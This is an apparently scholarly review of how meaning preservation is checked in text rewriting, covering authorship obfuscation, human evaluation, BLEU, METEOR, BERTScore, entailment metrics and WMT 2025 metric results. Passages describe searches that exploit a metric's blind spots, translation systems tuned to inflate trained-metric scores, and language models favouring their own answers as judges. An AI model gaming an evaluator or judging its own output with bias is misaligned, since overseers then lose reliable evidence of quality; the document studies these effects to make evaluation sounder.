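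### Checking meaning with questions

Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution*, object to meaning scores because an author who learns that a rewrite scored 0.8 doesn't know which sentence to repair. In their framework, the author decides whether to accept the rewrite after seeing the result of the check, so the author has to be able to understand that result.

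In one example, an obfuscator changes "The decision caused the team a big loss!" to "The advice caused the team a huge loss". Counting the words in common gives 5 out of 8. The three mismatches lower the score equally, but only the change from "decision" to "advice" matters, because it changes what caused the loss. Replacing "big" with "huge" is harmless, and "loss!" fails to match "loss" only because of the exclamation mark.

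Researchers borrowed a method from work on summarising, in which a program answers the same questions using each text. If the answer to "What caused the loss?" is "the decision" in one text and "the advice" in the other, the program has detected a change and located it. They used this method to compare obfuscators on essays and news articles of about 500 words. A simple baseline that translated texts into other languages and back did surprisingly well on every measure. At PAN in 2016, the assessor had given the worst possible readability grade to Keswani's translation program, which used an older kind of machine translation. Evaluations of one generation of technology, whether by people or programs, evidently don't carry over to the next.

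Question answering makes a check easier to interpret, but it can't guarantee that the meaning is unchanged, because it detects a change only if one of the questions covers it. For the driver's sentence, questions about who must report, what and when would get the same answers from Version A as from the original. The check would miss the change unless it also included a question about whether reporting is compulsory.

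### How recent studies check meaning

Researchers now rewrite text with large language models, whose output is far more fluent than anything at PAN, but concern about lost meaning remains. Much like the survey, *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) describes the earlier methods as damaging grammar through synonym swaps and possibly changing meaning through translation. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 brought in human readers, though not every study asked them about meaning.

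In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), researchers paid annotators about $15 an hour to compare pairs of rewrites. The annotators first chose the rewrite closer to a target author's style. They then read the original and chose the rewrite that better preserved its meaning, or answered "tie" or "neither". The "neither" option partly addresses the complaint about forced choices, because annotators can reject both rewrites, but a vote for one still means only that it was the better of the two.

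*AuthorMix* (2026), a study of a program that rewrites text in a chosen author's style, compared human ratings with automatic ones. On 250 items, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.32 for meaning, 0.19 for fluency and 0.11 for style. The human ratings of meaning correlated at 0.47 with MIS, an automatic score of whether each text implies the other, and the study treats this as validating the metric. That correlation is too weak to justify using MIS to approve single texts. But disagreement this large between raters would lower the correlation of even a perfect metric, so the figure may understate how well MIS works. The study's comparison of whole systems is more reliable, because human ratings and MIS scores both placed the new program level with one rival and ahead of the other three on meaning.

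The largest of these human checks comes from *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025). Language models tend to favour their own answers when judging, so the researchers replaced words with synonyms to make it harder for a model to recognise its own writing. They then had to rule out that the synonyms had made the answers worse. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change, in random order and without knowing which was which. Five people judged each pair, giving 2,500 judgements, and a binomial test (which checks whether a split differs from fifty-fifty by more than chance) showed no visible difference in quality.

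That supports the researchers' conclusion about average quality but is weaker evidence about individual answers. Suppose the synonyms ruined 2% of the answers, and annotators always preferred the original in those cases and otherwise chose at random. The originals would win 51% of the comparisons. With 2,500 judgements, chance can move the result by about two percentage points either way, so the test would probably miss this difference. The annotators also judged quality, and two equally good answers can say different things.

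### Searching against a metric

An obfuscator may try many rewrites before choosing one. *On divergence-based author obfuscation* (Bevendorff, Wenzel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that searches a huge space of variants for one whose style is different enough with the least loss of text quality. Nobody could read all those variants, so a program has to estimate the loss. This kind of search demands much more of an automatic check than scoring a single finished text does.

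Suppose, for illustration, that a check wrongly passes 2% of rewrites that have lost their meaning. An error rate that low would be excellent for checking a single rewrite. But if a program tries 100 independent rewrites, all of them bad, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The user sees only the rewrite that passed, so being told that the check catches 98% of bad rewrites would falsely reassure them.

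Most searches would also find some good rewrites, and the share of approved rewrites that are bad then depends on how rare the good ones are. Suppose 1,000 rewrites hide the author and 50 of them keep the meaning. If the check passes 90% of the good rewrites and 2% of the bad ones, it approves 45 good and 19 bad, so about 30% of its approvals are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 keep the meaning, it approves 9 good and about 20 bad, so about 69% are wrong. The PAN results suggest that good rewrites get rarer as a program hides the author more aggressively.

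Real rewrites of the same text are not independent, because they share many words. A check that rejects one bad rewrite will tend to reject others like it, which makes the true probability lower than 87%. Using the metric to guide the search tends to raise the probability, because the search moves towards rewrites that score well instead of drawing them at random. A rewrite can score well because it kept the meaning or because it contains an error that the metric can't detect, and the more rewrites the program tries, the more likely it is to find one with such an error. For example, if the metric doesn't distinguish "may" from "must", the search can swap them without lowering the score.

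For the same reason, a metric's record on ordinary texts is a poor guide to how it will perform inside a search. Researchers measure its correlation with human ratings on texts that nobody selected for their scores, but a search picks the texts that the metric is most likely to overrate.

Obfuscation researchers already know this problem from their work on safety. Altakrori and colleagues criticise earlier studies for testing an obfuscator against the classifier it had used to choose its changes, which makes the obfuscator look better than it is. A⁴NT gives an idea of the size of the effect. According to Gröndahl and Asokan, it reduced the performance of the classifier it was trained against to chance or below. But when its developers used ten other classifiers to predict bloggers' ages from the rewritten texts, the best still scored 62%, down from 87% on the originals.

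The final check of both meaning and safety should be one that the program did not use while searching for a rewrite. A second metric can serve if it doesn't miss the same errors as the first, which is hard to be sure of when both measure similar features of the text. A human reader misses errors too, but the program has had no chance to search for rewrites that exploit this. The assessor at PAN read very few texts, but none of the seven programs had been able to test its rewrites on the assessor first.

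## The case for human judgement as the standard

The PAN organisers relied on a human reader because the programs of the time were too weak. Researchers in natural language generation (NLG) have broader reasons for relying on people, and van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, call human evaluation the field's gold standard. There are four arguments for this view. One input has many good outputs, so a text that differs from a reference isn't necessarily wrong. Researchers can trust a metric only if it agrees with human judgements, so they can't use it to overrule those judgements. A text means what its readers take from it. One wrong fact can make a fluent text useless. Each argument is partly right, but they support different kinds of human evaluation, and none requires a person to rate every output.

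### One input, many good outputs

BLEU and similar metrics lower a text's score when its wording differs from the references. Van Miltenburg and Lin point out that several translations of a sentence can be equally valid, and that two good replies in open conversation may have different meanings.

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a program that describes hotels. Given a hotel's name and the fact that it has internet access, the program wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". Crowd workers gave this 6 out of 6. The metrics that count shared words gave it an average of 1.4 on the same scale, because the closest human reference was "the donatello has internet".

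Collecting more references doesn't obviously solve the problem. The metrics in this study did best on the dataset with two references per input and worse on the two datasets that averaged more than five, possibly because almost any sentence partly matches one of many references. The datasets also differed in other ways, so the number of references may not be the cause. Some references contained errors, such as "Fifth Floor does not allow childs", and a program that copied the error would score well for it.

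Even flawless reference texts become less useful as programs improve. Reiter (2026) notes in *NLG Evaluation* that large language models sometimes write better than people, and that in those cases it makes no sense to judge their text by how close it is to a human one.

These objections apply only to metrics that use reference texts. In the hotel example, a metric that compared the sentence's meaning with the input data gave the sentence 5 out of 6. Someone checking a rewrite always has the original to compare it with, so they don't need a reference text.

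Counting the words that a rewrite shares with its original rewards programs for changing little, as did the soundness measure submitted to PAN. In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, Reiter and Belz (2009) discuss a 2005 study in which Stent, Marge and Singhai used metrics to compare computer-written paraphrases with only the original sentence. The metrics correlated with ratings of adequacy but not of fluency. Reiter and Belz suspect that the metrics mostly measured how little the program had changed, and that raters also found the least changed sentences the most accurate. If so, the correlation would not hold for rewrites like Version A, which changes only one word of the driver's sentence.

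### Agreement with people as the test of a metric

A BLEU score of 0.6 can't be taken as a sign of quality until someone shows that people prefer texts with higher scores. Reiter and Belz, like Novikova and colleagues, therefore regard a metric as worth using only if it correlates with human judgement. BLEU's inventors seem to have held a similar view, since they proposed it as a supplement to human evaluation and the U in its name stands for "understudy".

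Reiter and Belz tested five metrics on wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, some written by people and others by several programs using the same data. In their first experiment, all the texts reported the same facts, and nine experienced forecast readers and 21 other people gave each text a single quality score. When the researchers left out the human forecasts, NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences, correlated at 0.84 with the experienced readers' scores. With the human forecasts included, no metric correlated significantly. Meteorologists had made the reference texts by rewriting the human forecasts, so every metric ranked those forecasts first, but the experienced readers ranked them third.

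In the second experiment, the texts also differed in content, and the meteorologists wrote their references from the raw data. Fourteen new expert readers rated clarity and accuracy separately on a seven-point scale.

| Source of the forecast | Who chose the facts | Clarity | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime | Program | 5.04 | 5.07 | 0.187 |
| pCRU-greedy | Person | 4.79 | 4.32 | 0.244 |
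| SumTime-Hybrid | Person | 4.61 | 3.96 | 0.281 |
| pCRU-roulette | Person | 4.54 | 3.89 | 0.221 |
| Human forecasters | Person | 4.50 | 4.11 | 0.227 |
| Template | Fixed rules | 4.04 | 4.46 | 0.106 |
| pCRU-random | Person | 3.64 | 3.79 | 0.162 |

NIST correlated at 0.70 with clarity. None of the five metrics correlated significantly with accuracy, with correlations ranging from −0.12 to −0.38. Readers ranked SumTime and Template, which did not take their facts from a human forecast, first and second for accuracy, but both ranked fifth or lower on every metric. Programs apparently scored higher on the metrics for reporting what a human forecaster would have reported, even when readers found another selection of facts more accurate.

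Reiter and Belz concluded that researchers could cautiously use metrics to supplement human evaluation of language quality, but should not use them to evaluate content. The evidence for both conclusions is weak. With seven sources, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant even on the lenient test they used, so they could have missed a moderate correlation between metrics and accuracy. They also acknowledged that under the strictest statistical rules, none of their correlations between metrics and human judgements would be significant.

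Novikova and colleagues ran 21 metrics on 2,460 outputs from three programs that wrote about restaurants and hotels. Three crowd workers rated each output for informativeness, naturalness and quality. On single outputs, the highest positive correlation between any metric and any rating was 0.33, and that metric was the number of words per sentence. The metrics correctly predicted which of two outputs people had rated higher, or that the two had tied, 31% to 50% of the time. Random scores did so 25% to 45% of the time. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, which may partly explain the metrics' weak results.

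The metrics were better at detecting bad outputs. The word-based metrics correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.5 for outputs that people rated as uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 for average and good outputs. People rated 79% of the outputs as good for informativeness, so the metrics were weakest on most of the data.

Novikova and colleagues also found the metrics reliable for comparing whole systems. In all three datasets, people found the system with the higher word-overlap scores more informative. But each dataset had only two systems, so all three comparisons would agree by chance one time in eight. The system that scored higher on word-based metrics didn't always have the higher average human ratings for naturalness and quality. Larger comparisons, such as those at WMT, provide much better evidence that metrics can rank systems.

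These studies show that researchers must check metrics against human judgements, but not that people must judge every output. Reiter and Belz compare metrics to surrogate measures in medicine, such as testing the amount of HIV in patients' blood instead of waiting to see how many die. Researchers need data on deaths to validate the blood test, but can then rely on the test for much of their work. A good enough metric could stand in for human readers in the same way.

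A metric can be right when a person is wrong. A hurried rater may overlook an incorrect number that a program finds by looking it up. The standard is careful judgement by suitable people, not every individual rating. The choice of raters also matters. In BLEU's original tests, its scores agreed better with raters who knew only the language of the translation than with bilingual raters, although only the bilingual raters could compare the translation with its source. A metric calibrated on the first group's ratings might measure how well a translation reads but be poor at measuring whether it kept the meaning.

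### Whether calibration carries over

Defenders of human evaluation can reply that a metric calibrated in one setting may fail in another. Reiter and Belz give an example from psychology, an intelligence test that some American school systems used to decide which children should go to special education classes. In the 1970s researchers found that its scores correlated with teachers' assessments of children of European descent, but not of other children. The original version of the test had been based only on people of European descent.

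Novikova and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a program to combine several metrics into one score. Its scores correlated highly with human ratings in one domain, but it did poorly when they moved it to another. The correlation for sentence length was 0.33 on one program's restaurant descriptions but at most 0.18 elsewhere.

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had people mark errors in short summaries of hotels' unique features written by language models. Simple word overlap correlated at 0.63 with the human judgements, and it often outperformed more complex methods applied to data outside their usual domain.

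A metric can also become invalid when the subject matter stays the same. If it works mainly by recognising bad outputs, as in Novikova and colleagues' data, its correlation with human ratings will fall as systems improve and bad outputs become rare. A validation done on last year's systems may therefore no longer hold.

Nobody can test a metric in every setting. Reiter and Belz suggest that a good theory of why a measure works can justify using a result in a new setting. Medical researchers likewise expect a surrogate measure to be biologically plausible as well as correlated with the outcome. Word overlap has little theory behind it beyond the intuition that similar wording will have similar effects. Testing for entailment in both directions has a stronger theoretical basis because it approximates the definition of a paraphrase, though the program that runs the test can still make mistakes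 on unfamiliar text.

So the reply is sound, but it means researchers have to collect new human ratings when the subject or type of text changes, or when a new generation of systems appears, though a sample is enough each time.

### What readers take from a text and do with it

Reiter and Belz also object that reference texts show what writers do, which isn't always what works best for readers. On this view, a text has kept its meaning if readers get the right information from it and can act on it. The most direct test, which NLG researchers call task-based evaluation, is to have people use the text and measure the outcome.

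Reiter and Belz describe several examples. In one early study, people followed instructions written by four algorithms, and the researcher counted their mistakes. In another, 2,000 smokers received either computer-written letters tailored to them or one of two kinds of control letter, and the researchers recorded how many in each group quit. That study took 20 months and cost £75,000. More typical ones took about six months and cost £20,000, and they all needed the goodwill of busy professionals. A study in which readers only said which weather forecast they preferred took two months and needed no outside funding.

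People's opinions of a text can differ from how well it works in use. In a study of intensive care for newborn babies, medical staff preferred graphs to written summaries but were more likely to make the correct decision with the summaries. Reiter and Belz caution that the staff were away from the ward and couldn't see the babies, so their preference might have made sense in normal practice. Still, if a text's meaning lies in what readers do with it, the argument counts against human ratings as well as metrics.

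Human ratings seem to track how well people can use a text more closely than automatic metrics do. In a series of natural language generation competitions, people had to identify an object from a computer-written description. Raters' scores for the adequacy of a description's content correlated strongly with how often people picked the right object. In an earlier round, none of the automatic metrics tested correlated significantly with people's speed or accuracy.

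In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) used a reading test to check whether simplified texts had kept their meaning. They took 60 paragraphs from news articles, each with three multiple-choice questions, and prepared eleven versions of each paragraph: the original, a human simplification and the outputs of nine systems. The 112 participants were native English speakers, who could be expected to understand the originals, so a fall in correct answers would suggest that a simplification had lost or changed information. The researchers also added an answer option for questions that participants could not answer from the passage.

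Participants answered 78% of questions correctly from the originals, 77% from the human simplifications and 76% from the best system's output. They answered 74% correctly from the output of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. With the worst system's output, they answered 20.5% correctly because it had deleted and invented so much.

Participants marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable even for the best system, a figure Agrawal and Carpuat emphasise, but they also marked 12% to 14% as unanswerable for the human-written texts, so it shows very little loss of meaning. The questions that participants found answerable from both human-written versions are more informative. The best score on these was 92%, so that system may have made the other 8% unanswerable. Even this could be an overestimate, because usually only one person answered each question for each version, and a second reader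 of the original might also have marked some of that 8% as unanswerable.

Like the question-answering check for obfuscated texts, the test can miss changes in meaning. In one original text, a roboticist says that an off-the-shelf drone will keep going and crash if it loses contact. The simplified version extends this claim to any drone. The question is about what happens to a typical drone, so a reader of either version will choose the right answer.

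Agrawal and Carpuat then used the results to check how well metrics ranked the nine systems. SARI, which compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with both the original and a human simplification, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with readers' accuracy, while BLEU had −0.19. The correlation for the number of edits between an output and its original was −0.16, but it became −0.66 without the worst system, so a calibration based on nine systems can depend on which systems are included. A program that answered the questions in place of people did better than SARI, at 0.84, though it had trouble separating systems of similar quality.

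Evaluation by use can be done on a large scale. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified texts in fields such as law, finance and biomedicine. Those who read the simplified texts answered questions correctly 3.9 percentage points more often. This is good evidence that the simplifications helped, but weaker evidence that they kept the whole meaning, because a simplification can remove a few facts and still raise the average score by making the rest clearer.

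Such studies are rare. Reiter complained in 2025 that evaluation by real-world impact was still almost unheard of in NLG, as it had been ten years earlier. He found this depressing in a field whose members tell everyone that AI will change their lives. In 2026 he cited a study of health advice to show what researchers miss. Language models responded well when given a description of the medical problem directly or when talking to a simulated patient, but much worse with real people, who often explain themselves confusingly.

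The shortage has other causes besides cost. Doctors can't ethically use a system on patients until there is good evidence that it works, so the most meaningful test has to come last. Success at one task may not predict success at another. The outcome of a task can also be right even though the meaning has changed. A driver who reads Version A, which says drivers "may" report an accident, might still report it within ten days because the insurer requires it. Someone who checked only whether drivers reported their accidents would conclude the rewrite was fine.

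### When one wrong fact ruins the text

Readers appear to care more about accuracy than about style. Reiter and Belz describe a comparison of weather forecasts in which readers sometimes found one forecast easier to read and the other more accurate. They judged the more accurate one better overall in 55% of these cases and the more readable one in 18%. Thomson and Reiter (2020) argue in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* that invented facts are unacceptable in journalism, financial reporting and medicine. An average score is therefore of little use in these fields.

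Their alternative is to have people find and mark each error. They tried it on 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, that three programs had written from match statistics.

1. Candidates mark up a text whose errors the researchers already know. Those who find at least 70% qualify. Of 18 people who tried, ten made no effort and four failed. Three of the four who passed went on to do the work.
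2. Three annotators read each report separately and mark every statement that is false, using any source they like. A statement that is missing from the program's data but happens to be true does not count as an error.
3. They give each error a type: wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, misleading context, impossible to check, or other. They also write a correction. If a sentence could be corrected in several ways, they choose the one with the fewest changes.
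4. The researchers combine the three sets of marks. They ignore trivial differences, such as whether someone highlighted "the" before a team's name, correct marks that break the instructions, and settle other disagreements by majority.

The annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report, including 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words and 19 misleading contexts. Their agreement on the type of error, corrected for chance, was 0.79, far higher than is usual for ratings of meaning. The researchers first corrected the marks that broke the rules, which will have raised the figure somewhat.

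Unlike a rating, the marks show where each error is and what the text should have said. They also reveal errors that a rater could easily overlook. In one example, the report describes the Grizzlies' scoring and continues, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas played for the other team, and the sentence misleads only because it follows one about the Grizzlies.

In 117 of the 418 cases, one of the three annotators had marked nothing, and Thomson and Reiter's inspection suggests that this person had usually overlooked the error. On average, each annotator missed about 9% of the errors on the final list. The true rate is probably higher, because an error that only one person noticed would not have had the majority needed to make the list.

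Thomson and Reiter used the list to test an automatic metric that extracts facts from a report and compares them with the match data. It found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names but could not detect any other type of error, so it caught only about a quarter of all the errors. It missed false claims about the half-time score, for example, because the data only gave points for each quarter and for the whole game. Researchers had previously reported scores above 90% on this metric for their systems.

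The protocol needs two changes to work for checking rewrites. Annotators would have to compare the rewrite with the original rather than with the facts, because correcting a mistake in the original still changes its meaning. They would also have to mark omissions, which the current rules don't cover because a text that leaves something out may contain nothing false.

The method costs about $30 per report in payments and fees, and takes half an hour of a researcher's time. Thomson and Reiter hoped that others would develop cheaper methods and validate them against this one. Reiter has since said that having experts mark errors is far better than rating. He also grants that a language model, used carefully as a judge, can often predict to some extent how useful a text will be.

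When errors must be very rare, human readers alone can't easily show that a system is accurate enough. Thomson and Reiter suggest that a sports report should contain fewer than one error on average, and ideally no more than 0.1, but that medical reports used in clinical decisions would probably need fewer than 0.001. Reiter likewise considers a medical system unacceptable if it is harmful in 0.1% of cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than one report in a thousand contains an error, people would have to check about 3,000 reports and find no errors. At $30 each, that would cost $90,000, and medical experts would charge more than the crowd workers who checked the basketball reports. The result would also apply only to the version tested and the kinds of cases in the sample. Reiter expects that safety evaluation will almost certainly have to include monitoring systems in use.

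## The case for automatic metrics

When developers pay people to check 3,000 texts, the results apply to only one version of a system, and a new version may be ready by the end of the week. People who favour automatic metrics point out that a metric can score thousands of texts quickly and cheaply, and that most metrics give the same text the same score every time. Developers can therefore run one after every change and keep only the changes that help.

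Defenders of automatic metrics argue that good ones are accurate as well as fast, because they rank systems in much the same order as people do. Few defenders want to dispense with human evaluation altogether. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, describe the usual arrangement in translation research, where metrics make experiments fast and human evaluation confirms what the metrics found. In the 2025 WMT campaign, for example, the organisers ranked the competing systems with metrics, then had people rate about 20 of them for each language pair. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the metric ranking might favour systems that produce many translations and use a metric to pick one, and that the human ranking would replace it.

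How far anyone should trust a metric depends partly on what it compares.

### Counting shared words

BLEU turns its count of shared word sequences into a score with this formula:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a program can't raise its score by repeating "the". BP is a brevity penalty, which keeps a program from scoring well by writing only the few words most likely to match. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the output.

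One can check a rewrite by comparing it with the original as the reference. The table shows this comparison for the four rewrites of "The driver must report the accident within ten days", ignoring capitals and full stops.

| Rewrite | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A ("may") | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Deadline left out | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
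| Police added | 9/12 | 7/11 | 5/10 | 3/9 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Version B (paraphrase) | 8/10 | 5/9 | 2/8 | 0/7 | 1 | 0 |

Version B, the only true paraphrase, comes last. It keeps "within ten days" and "report the accident", but it shares no run of four words with the original. BLEU multiplies its scores for each run length, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Version A comes first because BLEU gives every word equal weight, including the one that removes the driver's duty.

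Many researchers avoid zeros by smoothing, which replaces a count of zero with a small number. If Version B gets credit for half a four-word match, its score rises from 0 to 0.30. So people can reproduce a BLEU score only if they know the settings. Lavie and colleagues, who ran the 2025 comparison of metrics at WMT, list their BLEU settings, including the smoothing method, the treatment of capitals and the software version.

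BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets. They added up the matches over all the sentences before calculating the score, so zeros are rare and sentences that happen to match poorly matter less. The table uses BLEU to score single sentences, which it was never good at, but someone checking a rewrite needs a score for a single sentence.

METEOR, a metric from 2005, is more forgiving. It pairs each word of the output with at most one word of the reference, and it accepts different forms of a word ("report" and "reported") as well as synonyms from a dictionary. In the original version, the score is

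METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / pairs)³)

where P is the share of the output's words that have a partner and R is the share of the reference's words that have one. The formula gives R far more weight, so leaving words out costs more than adding them. A chunk is a run of paired words in the same order in both texts, so scattered matches lower the score.

Version A has eight pairs in two chunks and scores 0.88. Version B has eight pairs in three chunks and scores 0.86. The paraphrase now scores almost as high. Synonym matching would help with "automobile" for "car", but it does little here because synonym dictionaries rarely cover expressions like "must" and "has to".

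### Comparing vectors

A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. BERTScore uses it to match words that differ in spelling. The vectors depend on context, so "bank" gets a different one beside "river" than beside "loan". For an original with words x₁ to xₘ and a rewrite with words y₁ to yₙ, BERTScore finds each word's best match in the other text and averages the similarities:

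- Recall: R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- Precision: P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- Final score: F = 2PR / (P + R)

Low recall suggests that the rewrite has lost something, and low precision suggests that it has added something. Word order affects the scores only through the vectors.

A model tends to give "may" and "must" similar vectors because they appear in the same places in sentences. If, for illustration, their similarity is 0.8 and the other eight words in Version A match perfectly, Version A scores 8.8/9, or 0.98. If "has" and "to" each match "must" at 0.8 in Version B, precision is 0.96, recall is 0.98 and the final score is 0.97. Real vectors would give other figures, but the example shows how a metric can give a paraphrase a nearly perfect score and still fail to distinguish it from a sentence whose meaning has changed.

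Some metrics instead compute one vector for each whole text and take the cosine between the two vectors. This makes comparing many texts fast, because a program has to compute each text's vector only once. It works well for finding texts on the same subject. But a single vector has to summarise the whole text, so changing one word usually moves it only slightly, and less in longer texts.

### Learning from human ratings

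BLEU and BERTScore use fixed formulas. Developers of a trained metric start with examples that people have rated. They feed the texts into a language model that outputs a number, then adjust the model to bring its numbers closer to the human ratings, typically by minimising the average of (prediction − rating)².

BLEURT compares an output with a reference. Its developers first trained it on millions of automatically altered sentence pairs, then on human ratings of translations. COMET also uses the source text. The COMET-22 version was trained mainly on ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019. CometKiwi, a related metric, doesn't need a reference.

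Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent example, MetricX-25, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. The team at Google trained Gemma 3, an open language model, on public ratings that, according to Lavie and colleagues, came from the WMT campaigns of 2015 to 2023. Some raters had given an overall score and others had marked errors, so the team labelled each training example with the kind of rating the model should predict.

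A trained metric can in principle learn that a wrong number matters more than a missing comma, which a metric that only counts matching words cannot. What it learns depends on which texts the raters saw and what they were asked to judge. Translation raters usually judge overall quality, so a metric trained on their scores mixes accuracy with style. MeaningBERT avoids this because it was trained on ratings of meaning alone, given by people who compared simplified sentences with their originals. Even then, if the training examples contain few swaps like "may" for "must", the metric has little chance to learn that they matter.

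### Testing entailment and asking questions

Entailment metrics apply the two-way test that defines a paraphrase. A program estimates the probability of entailment in each direction, and the score is the lower of the two:

score = min(P(original ⇒ rewrite), P(rewrite ⇒ original))

Taking the average instead would let a high probability in one direction make up for a low one in the other. If the rewrite omits the deadline, the two probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.04. Their average is 0.51, which looks borderline even though the lower value is close to zero. A perfect entailment program would accept only Version B of the four rewrites, a better result than any of the word counts gave.

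Programs that check entailment make mistakes, and even a correct one can be stricter than its users want, as with the auburn fox in PAN's task description. Entailment concerns only what follows from a text, so the score doesn't measure how well the rewrite reads.

Question-answering metrics ask the same questions of both texts and compare the answers, by shared words or by similarity of meaning. A program writes the questions from facts in one of the texts, such as names, dates and actions. Questions written from the original reveal omissions. For example, "When must the driver report the accident?" has no answer in the version without a deadline. Questions written from the rewrite reveal additions, since the original has no answer to "To whom must the driver report the accident?" A metric needs questions from both texts to find both kinds of error, and even then it can detect only the changes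 that its questions cover.

### How well metrics rank translation systems

The best evidence for metrics comes from WMT. In 2025 Lavie and colleagues tested 48 scoring programs on 16 language pairs. For 14 of the pairs, people marked the errors in each translation and then gave it a score from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). For the other two, the score was calculated from the marked errors, generally by subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

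The simplest test takes every pair of translation systems and counts how often a metric and the human raters agree on which is better. The organisers' main measure, soft pairwise accuracy, also takes confidence into account. For each pair of systems it compares two p-values, one from the human scores and one from the metric's, which express how clearly one system beats the other:

soft pairwise accuracy = average of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

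If people clearly prefer one system (p = 0.01) but the metric can't separate the two (p = 0.50), the pair contributes 0.51 instead of counting as right or wrong. The two measures gave very similar results. A separate test takes pairs of translations of the same passage and counts how often the metric matches the raters' judgment of which is better or whether they are equally good.

The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references, using the simple count for systems.

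| Metric | What it uses | Pairs of systems | Pairs of translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Word vectors | 79.5% | 55.8% |
| chrF | Shared strings of letters | 78.3% | 55.4% |
| BERTScore | Word vectors | 77.2% | 55.3% |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| MetricX-25 | Training on ratings | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| COMET-22 | Training on ratings | 70.1% | 53.9% |
| CometKiwi | Training, no reference | 51.5% | 48.4% |
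| Sentinel-cand | The translation alone | 57.3% | 49.4% |
| Sentinel-src | The source text alone | 47.6% | 19.3% |

The organisers included the two Sentinel programs to check the test itself. As expected, Sentinel-src does no better than chance at ranking systems, because it has no access to the translations. It gives all translations of a passage the same score, so it is right only when people rated two of them equally, which must have happened about 19% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would therefore be right about 40% of the time.

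Against these baselines, the claim that metrics rank systems much as people do is fairly well supported. BLEU, which is more than twenty years old, matched human rankings on about three in four pairs of systems, and the best entrant, a prompted language model, reached 85%. For single translations, even the best result in the table is only 16 points above chance.

The trained metrics had done well in earlier years. They did poorly this time partly because some developers now tune their translation systems to score highly on them. When Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems that had probably been tuned this way, COMET-22's soft accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.77, level with BLEU, whose result hardly changed. But Sentinel-cand, which judges only how the translation reads, improved even more, from 0.57 to 0.68. This may be because tuning against COMET also inflates scores on similar metrics,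 or because the remaining systems are easier to tell apart. The organisers advise developers not to evaluate a system with a metric they used to train it.

The older metrics measure closeness to a reference translation, so they are bound to be less accurate when the reference is bad. On language pairs where people had rated the human reference translation poorly, the soft accuracy of BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 was about 0.15 lower than on pairs with excellent references. However, the comparison covers only a few language pairs, which also differ in other ways.

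### How large a difference has to be

Developers who test every change need to know whether a small gain is real. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a score difference must be for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction. The threshold was 3.0 points for BLEU, on its usual scale of 0 to 100, and 0.017 for COMET-22, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

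A difference of only 0.87 BLEU points has an 80% chance of being a statistically significant difference in BLEU score. A developer whose change adds one point can therefore be fairly sure of a similar BLEU result on another sample of texts, but has little reason to think that readers would notice. This weakens the argument that metrics are useful because they are fast, since they are most useful for large differences and many of the changes a developer wants to test are small. The organisers add that their thresholds do not replace significance tests or human evaluation.

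Gao and colleagues measured how misleading a metric can be on its own. The metric was a language model prompted to score texts on the same scale as people, and they used its scores to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two translation systems. Because the model could score every text, the intervals were very narrow, but they contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. Scoring more texts would have narrowed them further without correcting the bias. When the researchers corrected the metric with a small set of human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

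The number of human ratings saved depends on the correlation between human and metric score differences, which averaged only 0.17 to 0.25 across six translation datasets. A metric with that correlation would save 3% to 6% of the ratings. Strong trained metrics do better. MetricX, for example, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU did. With only 20 rated texts, the standard version of the test found differences that didn't exist in up to 12% of simulations, instead of the intended 5%. An alternative based on random reshuffling stayed at about 5%.

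### Spotting the worst and the best translations

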